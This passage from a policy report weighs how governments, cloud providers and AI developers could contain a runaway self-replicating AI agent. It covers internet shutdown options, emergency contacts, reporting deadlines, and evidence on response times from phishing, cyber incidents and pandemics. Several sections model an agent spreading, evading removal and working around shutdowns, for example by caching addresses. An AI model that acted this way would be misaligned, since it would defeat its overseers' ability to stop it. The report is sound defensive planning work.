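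- **Withdrawing routes.** This is what Egypt did, on a global scale. Networks find each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, and if all the largest backbone providers withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect and reverse the change.
- **Shutting down the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical option. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also store the numerical addresses and not need the lookups.
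- **Disconnecting the hardware.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some, and Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies coped with the same outage.

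A partial shutdown could still slow the spread. In the earlier made-up example from Crawley and Tanaka's model, 15% of agents drop out per round and the population doubles about every 12 hours. A shutdown that blocked 60% of successful break-ins would raise the doubling time to about three and a half days, and one that blocked 80% would make the population shrink.

But responders use the internet too. If the shutdown that blocks 80% also makes removal so difficult that only 5% of agents drop out per round, the population grows again, doubling every three and a half days. Responders therefore need another way to communicate during a shutdown, set up and tested beforehand.

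Delay matters as well. If the population doubles every 12 hours, it quadruples in the day that the domain name records take to expire.

Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that planning ahead with other countries and companies could make faster local, regional and national measures possible. He deliberately leaves out smaller steps such as cutting power to a data center. If responders know which building the AI is in, cutting the power would usually do less damage than disconnecting a whole country.

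### What carries over to AI developers

The authentication step in SOP 303 would be useful for AI, because a forged shutdown order could take a company's model offline for hours. The government should arrange in advance a quick way for developers to confirm that an order is genuine, ideally with a backup that does not depend on the developer's own systems, in case an agent has broken into them.

California's six-hour rule is also a good model for delegated powers. Under a similar rule, a duty officer's order to a developer would lapse unless the government applied to a court within a few hours. India's experience suggests that a committee of officials from the same government is a poor substitute for a court, and that a time limit needs a rule against endless renewal, such as requiring new evidence for each extension.

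The danger of abuse seen in network shutdowns applies most clearly to public AI services. Ordering a popular chatbot offline before an election would resemble the platform blocks in Access Now's count, and a government could easily describe the chatbot as unsafe. An order to stop an internal test, by contrast, does not cut off anyone's emergency calls or prevent a protest, and the company can usually afford to go to court. So it makes sense to let officials stop a test on weaker evidence than they would need to shut down a public service.

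The studies of violence during blackouts provide little evidence about AI agents, because they concern how people behave when they lose contact with each other. Protesters can also still march without phones, whereas an agent stops working if the developer switches off the only model that runs it.

Outsiders would also find it harder to notice misuse. Renesys could see from anywhere in the world that Egypt's internet routes had disappeared, and Access Now can count shutdowns that governments deny. An order to stop a model inside a company's laboratory would leave no such trace, so the public would depend on the government or the company to disclose it.

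## Do standing contacts between governments, cloud companies and AI developers save time?

A standing contact can save days when the person able to stop a problem doesn't know the problem exists. The best evidence comes from online fraud, because researchers have timed the removal of thousands of fake websites. The same research suggests that a contact who can only pass messages on saves much less time, and few of the government contacts set up for AI so far can do more than pass messages on.

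### What a contact needs in order to work

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on July 17 but took three more days to link their investigations, so organizations need more than each other's phone numbers. With a useful standing contact, a named person or duty desk answers at any hour, and both sides have already agreed on a secure channel, what the law lets them share, and how to verify requests.

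Governments already have a network of standing contacts for cybercrime. Under the Budapest Convention, each member country names a contact who is available day and night and can have evidence preserved for another country before someone deletes it. Handing the evidence over usually still takes a formal legal request, and a 2013 review for the US president found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The network therefore saves much more time in preserving evidence than in obtaining it.

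Proof of identity matters because many companies act on requests without checking them. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes a Dutch experiment in which campaigners posted a text from 1871 with ten internet providers and then complained that it infringed copyright. The copyright had expired long before, but seven of the providers removed the text, taking between three hours and three days. Nobody defended the text, so a real customer might have fared better, but the result strengthens the case for an authentication step like the one in SOP 303.

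### Who would answer the phone

In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It lists what AI developers, cloud companies and their customers should include in a report, and which legal protections apply. Hugging Face could have used the playbook in July to ask several AI developers at once whether they recognized the attack. But the playbook gives CISA no power to stop a model.

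President Trump announced a second federal contact, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, 2026. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role. According to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

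A developer with an emergency could now reasonably call CISA, the task force or the NIST unit that tests its models. Unless these offices agree on which of them takes the first call, the new office could slow the response.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not directly help victims outside the group. The Center for a New American Security warned in November 2025 that voluntary sharing with the government already faced obstacles and would probably become less adequate as companies had more to lose from transparency.

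The national AI institutes have an international network for research and joint testing. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, considers it the most promising home for rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. The institutes know the models and have agreements with leading developers. But they test models over several weeks, and to handle emergencies at any hour they would need duty rosters and staff with permission to act.

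Contact between the United States and China is more limited. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2025, CNAS was still recommending that the US government discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

A hotline between the two governments would also depend on political relations. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. Technical staff may find it easier to keep talking. Chatham House cites the response to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread worldwide in 2017, as a case where channels between experts worked outside ordinary diplomacy.

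### What the reporting deadlines are good for

Reporting laws also create contacts, because they name an office that must receive a report. Their deadlines differ widely.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
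| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" |

If copies of an agent doubled every 12 hours, their number would grow 64-fold in 72 hours and about a thousandfold in five days. Even if they doubled only once a week, their number would more than quadruple in 15 days. The developer's attempt to contain the incident will usually have succeeded or failed before a 15-day report is due.

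A report that arrives this late can still help officials learn, because the company has had time to find out what happened and several such reports may show a pattern. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is suited to learning. It requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not what is still running or who can stop it. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

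SB 53's 24-hour rule is more useful for containment, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of those require that somebody has been hurt. The developer must also work out which authority is appropriate, which could be, for example, any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Agreeing on a contact in advance would save the time spent working this out.

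The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy, hospitals and other essential services, is better designed. An organization sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Officials can start helping on the first day, and the organization doesn't have to explain the cause before it understands it.

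### Four hours or four days

Phishing websites imitate a bank or another company to steal passwords. The imitated company, or a firm it hires, asks the site's host to remove it. The host is often in another country and has usually never dealt with the company, so these cases are a fair test of how much time a prompt request can save.

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour in spring 2007. The median site lasted 20 hours, but a few survived for weeks and raised the average to 62 hours. The true average was lower, because they left out sites that had disappeared before the first check.

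They estimated that a site had about 18 victims if it came down within a day, and eight more for each further day. At their figure of $572 per victim, a five-day delay costs about $23,000 per site. The victim numbers are rough because only 20 sites provided usable daily figures.

In January 2008 they looked at attacks on two brands owned by one online company and compared the sites on the company's own list with those it had missed.

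| Where the fake site was | Company knew of it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 hours on average (240 sites) | 114.7 hours (155 sites) |
| Hijacked computers | 3.5 hours (105 sites) | 103.8 hours (88 sites) |

Moore and Clayton attribute this difference mainly to notification. Hosts generally complied quickly once someone told them about a site, without a court order or a law setting out what the request should contain. The sites that the company missed may also have been harder to remove, which could explain some of the difference. But it probably doesn't explain most of it, because the gap was about 100 hours for both kinds of hosting.

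Hosts had to learn what phishing was before they could act so quickly. Around 2003, complaining that a fake site had copied a bank's logo often worked better than reporting it as phishing. Hosts also tended to respond slowly the first time criminals used their service and faster after that. A cloud company may likewise respond slowly to its first call about a runaway agent, and a standing contact who already knows what such an agent looks like could prevent that delay.

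### When firms kept their lists to themselves

Banks usually hired specialist firms to remove phishing sites. If one firm found a site that imitated a rival's client, it didn't tell the rival. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, measured the effect by combining lists from several sources. Sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible firm never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned late, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

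Sharing would have helped one firm's clients much more than the other's. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, totalled the hours that phishing sites were online over six months. He estimated that sharing would have cut the total by 58% for one firm's clients, from 1,005,000 hours to 418,000, and by 22% for the other's, from 78,000 to 61,000. These estimates assume that the firms would have removed the extra sites as quickly as the ones they already knew about.

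An executive at Cyveillance, one of the companies in this business, objected on the blog that forced sharing would punish the firms that had invested most in detection. He argued that these firms would leave the market and banks would have only the weakest providers. The uneven gains give his argument some support, but antivirus companies had shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s and were still in business. The researchers thought the banks could insist on sharing because they paid the firms. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reported in April 2009 that the firms were still refusing to share.

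AI developers could face the same problem if one of them builds much better monitoring than the others. Large customers could help by making incident sharing a condition of their contracts.

A later case suggests what sharing can achieve. *Global Phishing Survey* (Aaron and Rasmussen, 2010) recorded 126,697 phishing attacks in the second half of 2009, 84,250 of them by a gang known as Avalanche. The gang hosted each phishing site on many hijacked home computers, so only the company that sold the web address, or the registry above it, could take the site down. In October, security companies and the gang's targets met in Seattle, began sharing private data and reported new phishing addresses directly to the sellers, according to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*.

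Avalanche's sites lasted less than half as long as other phishing sites on average, even though this kind of hosting usually makes removal slower. But the average covers July to December, so some of the difference may predate the meeting in Seattle. The gang's web addresses also looked alike and were easy to recognize. Other phishing sites stayed up longer than in the first half of the year, perhaps because Avalanche took up so much of the defenders' time.

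The median lifetime of all phishing sites fell from 19.5 hours to under 12 over two years, according to SecurityWeek. But *Global Phishing Survey 2H2010*, by the industry group APWG, found that lifetimes rose sharply again in late 2010.

In *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Defenders detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. Better contacts might shorten those seven hours but would do little to speed up detection.

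### When a contact only forwards the message

Websites with images of child sexual abuse stayed up much longer than phishing sites, although the material is illegal almost everywhere and an international network of hotlines takes reports of it. Moore and Clayton examined 2,585 sites reported to Britain's Internet Watch Foundation in 2007. The sites stayed up for an average of 30 days (719 hours) and a median of 12 days. The average was more than 150 times that for phishing sites the imitated company knew about.

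The foundation contacted British hosts directly and expected removal within 48 hours. For a site abroad, it notified the police there and sometimes a local hotline, then took no further action. It told the researchers that it was not allowed to send removal notices outside the UK. A national police agency might pass the report to a local force, which might collect evidence before telling the host. Banks contacted the host directly, whatever country it was in.

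The researchers did not know how the criminals had hosted these sites, so technical obstacles may account for part of the delay. Police also have good reason to leave a site up for a while if they are trying to catch the people behind it. Even so, the delay was a predictable result of sending each report through several offices that could not remove the site themselves.

An AI emergency plan could easily repeat this mistake if it required a developer to tell its own government, which would tell a foreign government, which would tell a cloud company there. The developer should call the cloud company directly and inform both governments at the same time.

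A contact also needs a reason to act. Banks largely ignored websites that recruited people to move stolen money, because the sites harmed all banks a little and no single bank was responsible for them. Volunteers tried to remove the sites, and 67 of them stayed up for 308 hours on average. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, by Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, reports that defense against online crime still depends heavily on volunteers. Similarly, there might be no one responsible for stopping a runaway agent that did a little damage to each of thousands of small companies.

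### Years of preparation, days of action

Three larger operations show how much work can come before a fast takedown.

| Operation | Preparation | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | About four weeks to organize blocking across more than 100 national and other internet domains | Every day from April 1 |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 29 months from the start of the German investigation | Servers seized within days in January; program removed from infected computers on April 25 |
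| FBI web shell removal, 2021 | 38 days from disclosure of the flaws to the warrant | Hundreds removed within four days of the warrant |

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of computers and made them check a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Researchers and companies, including Microsoft, formed a working group to register or block the addresses before the worm's makers could use them. In March 2009, a new version raised the number of possible addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day, starting on April 1. The group already had contacts at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, and used them to reach the registries that manage the addresses in time. A later review concluded that the group had kept the makers from controlling the infected computers but had failed to remove the worm, which remained on millions of them.

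Emotet was a network of infected computers that its operators rented to other criminals. Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and used them to send out an update. The update removed the program from the infected computers three months later, but Emotet was back by November.

The FBI operation dealt with web shells, small programs that intruders had left on email servers so that they could return. Many owners had removed them by April 2021, but hundreds had not. A federal court in Texas let the FBI send each remaining web shell a command to delete itself. The FBI did not repair the flaw or look for other malicious programs. A 2016 change to the court rules allowed it to use a single warrant for computers all over the country. This legal power, created in advance, clearly saved steps, although nobody has measured how many days it saved.

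Much of this preparation could not have happened earlier. Police had to find Emotet's servers before they could seize them, and responders can't map an AI agent's copies before it escapes. But governments and companies can work out in advance whom to contact at registries and cloud companies, and lawyers can draft most of a warrant application. If an agent spreads within hours, these may be the only preparations finished in time.

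### Antitrust, liability and borders

Competitors that agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law. If several AI developers jointly decided to suspend their models or delay a release, a court might treat this as such an agreement, even if their motive was safety. Telling another company which of its servers an AI agent has broken into carries far less legal risk. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts such sharing from antitrust law.

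The antitrust exemption covers signs of cyber threats and defenses against them. It may not cover a warning that a new model deceives its testers, or a joint pause in training. Congress also let the act lapse for six weeks in late 2025. Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing facts and then deciding separately what to do, which is enough for most containment.

Fear of lawsuits could delay the first call even when antitrust is not an issue. A developer that tells a stranger "our agent broke into your servers" is giving evidence to a possible plaintiff, so its lawyers will want to read the message first. The lawyers could approve a standard message in advance. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the state may forward them to the federal government or the legislature.

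A cloud company worries instead that a customer will sue if it disconnects the wrong account. US copyright law offers one way to handle this, by giving legal protection to a host that promptly removes material after a valid complaint. If the customer formally objects, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the dispute has gone to court. A similar rule could work for AI services, with legal protection for the cloud company and a right of appeal for the customer, but the service would need to get back online much faster.

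Requests that cross borders may need agreements between governments. Chatham House recommends drafting these agreements before a crisis, settling the main obligations and including optional parts that governments can adapt to the event. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases and drew on a draft that had existed for years. Countries first proposed such an amendment in 2009, so the case shows that a draft can be ready when governments are willing to agree, but it is weak evidence about emergencies.

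The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 is a better example. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later. That is very fast for a treaty, and they could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The treaty came too late to help with Chernobyl. But it requires member countries to report a dangerous accident at once and to keep a contact point available around the clock, so governments don't have to negotiate these duties during the next accident.

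## How could one show that preparation shortened a response?

OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have caught the July attack in time. This may be right, but neither it nor any other claim that preparation saves time can be tested directly, because nobody can run the same emergency both with and without a plan. Researchers instead compare different emergencies, or different places in the same emergency, but the places that prepare usually differ from the others in many other ways. The recorded times are also less reliable than they look.

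### When the clock starts and stops

Most studies use some of five dates: when the problem began, when someone detected it, when they told the authorities, when the response started and when it ended. Security companies call the average time from beginning to detection the "mean time to identify", and the average time from detection to resolution the "mean time to contain" or "mean time to recovery".

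Investigators usually reconstruct the start date of an incident afterwards. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from Uganda, gives the rules for choosing it. An outbreak of a disease that is always present begins when cases rise above a preset level, while an outbreak of any other disease begins when the first known patient falls ill. A team that traces the outbreak to an earlier patient therefore adds days to its own recorded detection time. AI incidents have the same problem, since the July attack could be counted from May or from July.

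Slow cases tend to drop out of the data. Suppose ten outbreaks start on the same day, five lasting 10 days and five lasting 60. A review on day 30 that counts only finished outbreaks finds an average of 10 days, when the true average is 35. Statisticians can correct for this by counting an open case as "at least 30 days", but only if someone has recorded it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) points out that a cyber incident enters the databases only after someone detects, reports and records it, and that companies have little incentive to report. The slowest cases of all, intrusions that nobody ever notices, are missing from the data entirely.

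Better-prepared places also find more incidents, including mild ones that are quick to resolve. This lowers their average response time even if they handle serious incidents no faster. Changes in recording can also mislead. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed organizations that adopted a method for scoring their cyber risks. They recorded fewer incidents afterwards, but the study attributes part of the fall to changes in how they recorded them. Financial companies, which had kept the best logs from the start, recorded only 4% to 9% fewer.

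Mean recovery times can mislead even when every date is correct. If nine incidents last one day and a tenth lasts 91, the mean is 10 days. If all ten last one day the next year, the mean falls by 90%, perhaps through luck alone. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulations at Google to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for judging whether a change has helped. De Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, similarly criticize using means for rare events. The median is one day in both years, so luck affects it less. But it does not reflect the 91-day incident, which probably did most of the damage, so a good study should report the full distribution of recovery times.

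### A plan that does nothing and seems to save nine days

In this invented example, everyone takes 4 days to deal with a familiar threat and 20 days to deal with a new one, whether or not they have a plan.

| | Prepared places | Unprepared places |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar threats (4 days each) | 80% of cases | 20% of cases |
| New threats (20 days each) | 20% of cases | 80% of cases |
| Average response | 7.2 days | 16.8 days |

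The prepared places average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 days, and the unprepared ones average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.8 days. The plans therefore appear to save 9.6 days, even though they save none.

A district that has cholera every year is likely to write a cholera plan, but its staff would recognize cholera quickly even without one, so a fast response there doesn't show that the plan helped. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing responses with and without plans separately for familiar and new threats, which requires a record of which threats were familiar.

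The same effect can hide a benefit. Suppose plans cut the response to new threats from 20 days to 15 and leave the response to familiar threats at 4 days, but governments give the plans first to the places that face the most new threats. If 80% of threats are new in the prepared places and 20% in the unprepared ones, the average response takes 12.8 days in the prepared places and 7.2 days in the unprepared ones, so the plans appear to slow the response.

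### Better comparisons

A control group removes some of these errors. Suppose a region adopts a plan and its average response time falls from 20 days to 12. If similar regions without a plan went from 20 days to 15 over the same years, perhaps because laboratories everywhere got faster, the plan saved about three days rather than eight. This comparison requires response times measured the same way before and after the plan, and control regions that show how response times would have changed without it. Researchers can check whether response times in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Regions that volunteer for a plan can mislead the comparison because they may have been improving already.

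If a government cannot introduce a plan everywhere at once, it can test the plan by introducing it in random order. For example, it could draw lots to choose five more regions every three months and use the regions still waiting as the control group. Every region eventually gets the plan, which makes the experiment easier to defend. For the comparison to work, there must be enough emergencies in each period, officials must follow the random order instead of starting with the keenest regions, and the regions still waiting must not copy the plan early.

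Recording a time for each stage helps researchers check why a response got faster. A shutdown power granted in advance should shorten the decision but not detection. If detection speeds up just as much, something else has probably changed. The times need to come from a log kept during the emergency, with stages defined the same way everywhere. OpenAI's account of July 19 has no such breakdown, so if a similar alert came, nobody outside the company could tell how much decision time its new 30-minute rule saved.

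All of these designs need many emergencies. Suppose about two-thirds of response times fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. By a standard calculation, a study would then need about 33 responses with the plan and 33 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the plan halves response time. If the plan cuts response time by only a fifth, the study would need about 315 of each. Thailand's outbreak records are large enough for either study, but far too few AI incidents have published timelines for even the smaller one.

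Unannounced drills can supply more cases, and their starting time is known exactly. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 drills at 69 hospital departments, clinics and urgent care centers in New York, New Jersey and the U.S. Virgin Islands. An actor with fake pink eye walked in and complained of fever and a cough. In the scenario, the actor had caught bird flu from a sick duck in Central Park.

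Staff put the actor in an isolation room in 52 of 73 drills, after a median of 11 minutes. This median leaves out the other 21 drills, in which they never isolated the actor. If those count as slower than the 52, the median for all 73 rises to between 11 and 19 minutes, probably near the upper end.

Staff both masked and isolated the actor in 60% of these drills. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports a figure of 78% for an earlier round in New York City. The lower figure does not prove that hospitals became less ready, because the two rounds differed in how familiar the threat was, as the places in the invented example do. The earlier actors had signs of measles or the respiratory disease MERS and a travel history that fit the disease, whereas the bird flu patient had not traveled. In 2026, staff asked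 about travel in 80% of the drills, but asked on arrival about sick birds or other animals in only 10%. The mix of facilities had also changed, although emergency departments alone managed only 55% in 2026.

Neither round tested whether a particular preparation worked. To test that, a health department could recruit 100 hospitals, give a new plan to 50 randomly chosen ones, and then send actors to all 100. It would need the hospitals' consent, a way to keep the dates secret, and a rule for ending a drill before it delayed a real patient's care. An AI developer could do the same by planting a harmless imitation of a runaway agent in the test runs of randomly chosen teams, some with a playbook and some without. It would then time how long each team took to pause the agent. The result would show how fast people respond to that scenario, but a real emergency might be harder to recognize.

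### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 allowed researchers to compare preparation with results in most countries, using two sets of scores from before the pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, grades 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, developed it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary World Health Organization (WHO) assessment of 19 areas of health security. The WHO designed it to help countries track their own progress, not to rank them.

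In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more COVID-19 deaths per million people by July 1, 2020, the reverse of what one would expect. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither score predicted deaths in a model that included the share of people aged 65 and over. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests that compared it with pandemic outcomes.

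Haider and colleagues also measured speed, which few of these studies did. They counted the days from December 31, 2019, to the first confirmed case in each of the 26 countries outside China that had found one by February 20. The median was 26 days for the best-prepared group, 30 for the middle group and 27 for the least prepared. Once they excluded Nepal, an outlier, the risk of importing cases from China, estimated from air travel, explained 63% of the variation, and adding the index explained very little more.

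This is weak evidence that preparation made no difference to speed. Only two of the 26 countries were in the least-prepared group. The count combines the time until an infected traveler arrived, which nobody knows, with the time doctors took to spot the infection. The 26 also exclude any country that had cases in January but detected none until March.

Later studies corrected for two distortions in the death figures. Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their deaths, and many well-prepared countries have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American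 rate. This adjustment for age changed the correlation with the index from 0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. With national income held constant, each five extra points on the index was associated with a death ratio 0.21 lower (margin of error 0.06 to 0.37), or roughly 12% of the world average of 1.79.

The result also depends on when deaths are counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared index scores with deaths in major EU countries and Britain. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, but there was none by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

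There are two reasons to be cautious about the favorable result for 183 countries. It depends on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead. According to the GHS Index website, NTI, which helps produce the index, also employed some of the researchers.

The items closest to emergency preparation were not strongly correlated with deaths either. Countries that exercised their response plans had slightly fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.12), and those with better emergency operations had about as many as the rest (−0.03). Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Emergency planning had a stronger correlation (−0.27), but it was barely distinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for income. Government effectiveness had a much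 stronger one (−0.60), but planners can't put an effective government in place before the next emergency. The United States had the highest score in the world, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower death ratio.

The WHO evaluations have a similarly mixed record. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that the scores were weak predictors of COVID-19 deaths in 96 countries, although higher scores were associated with better results for other infectious diseases.

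Even a firm link between scores and deaths would be weak evidence about response time. Deaths over two years also depend on vaccines, later policies and whether people follow advice, so a country could respond within days and still lose many people the following winter.

### Do tested plans make data breaches cheaper?

Companies that sell security services often cite IBM's annual survey of data breaches as evidence for planning. IBM (2023) reported that organizations with a response team and a tested plan took 252 days on average to identify and contain a breach, compared with 306 days for those with neither. A breach also cost less at organizations that did a lot of planning and testing ($3.62 million) than at those that did little or none ($5.11 million).

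The breakdown of the 54-day difference suggests that the plan explains only part of it. The better-prepared organizations identified breaches 22 days sooner, before anyone had a reason to open a response plan. They probably had better security in general, which could also explain some of the remaining 32 days. A narrower result in the same survey is more relevant to playbooks. Victims of ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, took 68 days to contain the attack with automated response playbooks and 80 days without them. But companies that can afford such playbooks may differ in many other ways.

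The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the interviews. IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors the survey, analyzes the data and publishes the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) states that the sample is not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that it probably contains too many organizations with mature security programs. It also states that the analysis leaves out some characteristics of organizations that might explain the results. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the trend is uncertain too. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that the average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days in the 2025 edition to 247 in the 2026 edition, a change that could easily come from the choice of companies.

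### Four grades of evidence

The historical record contains few controlled comparisons, so judging it means deciding how much to trust weaker evidence. The grades below rank kinds of study by how well they rule out other explanations, but studies within a grade can still differ a lot. For example, Moore and Clayton's comparison of phishing sites is stronger correlational evidence than IBM's survey because the comparison covers a single company in a single month. An anecdote can also be persuasive if a log shows exactly which step disappeared. But a study at any grade that measures deaths or costs is only indirect evidence about speed.

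| Grade | What researchers compare | Example | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | One emergency with a guess about how it would otherwise have gone | OpenAI's estimate for its newer monitoring | The guess may be wrong |
| Correlation | Prepared and unprepared places or organizations | IBM's breach surveys; preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths | The groups differ in other ways |
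| Before and after | The same organizations before and after a change | The study of cyber risk scoring | Something else changed, including how people recorded incidents |
| Controlled comparison | Organizations that made the change and similar ones that did not, ideally chosen by lot | The proposed drills at 100 hospitals | There are too few cases, or the drills are unlike real emergencies |

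## Did standing US coordination bodies speed the response to SolarWinds and Log4Shell?

The United States already had a system for handling major cyber incidents before SolarWinds and Log4Shell. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into federal agencies through a tampered software update. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free program that developers had built into thousands of other products. CISA reacted to both within a day. But the SolarWinds attackers had already been inside some networks for nine months, and organizations were still finding computers with the Log4Shell flaw long after the fix came out.

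### Who can do what

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, set the basic structure in July 2016. In a major incident, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) helps victims protect their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence's office coordinates intelligence. The three work together in a Unified Coordination Group, which may also include companies. Senior White House officials can form a group, and any two agencies that regularly take part in federal cyber policy can ask for one.

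| Body or power | Purpose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Coordination Group | Coordinates agencies and companies during one major incident | Cannot give orders to its members |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016) | Describes each organization's role in more detail | Guidance only |
| Emergency directive | Lets CISA order civilian federal agencies to act on a threat | Does not cover the military, intelligence agencies or private companies |
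| Binding operational directive | Lets CISA set lasting rules for the same agencies, such as deadlines for fixing flaws | CISA cannot fine an agency |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC, 2021) | Lets CISA and companies share information and plan together | Voluntary |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) | Investigated major incidents afterwards | Could not compel anyone to give evidence |

Only the two kinds of directive are standing authority in the strict sense. The law lets CISA issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, without the finding that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require.

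The government lacked such powers in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software. DHS needed permission from individual agencies before it could scan their networks for the flaw, and negotiating that permission delayed some scans by days. Scanning a network is a smaller step than disconnecting part of it, so an order to disconnect might well have taken longer.

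### SolarWinds: nine months to notice, one night to act

Many federal agencies used Orion, a SolarWinds program, to monitor their networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, first dated the break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). Its full review, *Cybersecurity* (2022), moved the date back to January 2019. The intruders hid a back door in Orion updates that SolarWinds began sending out in March 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received one, and the intruders picked a much smaller number to spy on, including at least nine federal agencies.

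The Department of Justice was the first federal agency to notice signs of the SolarWinds breach, in late May 2020. Staff saw a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet but did not realize how extensive the problem was, according to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*.

Under PPD-41, the first agency to learn of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. The Justice Department did notify CISA. But according to *The DOJ discovered the SolarWinds breach months before it was made public* (techspiro5, 2023), a repost of WIRED's account, the National Security Agency heard about the discovery only in January 2021, on a call among several agencies. Better contacts might not have helped much in May 2020, because the department would have had only one odd server to report.

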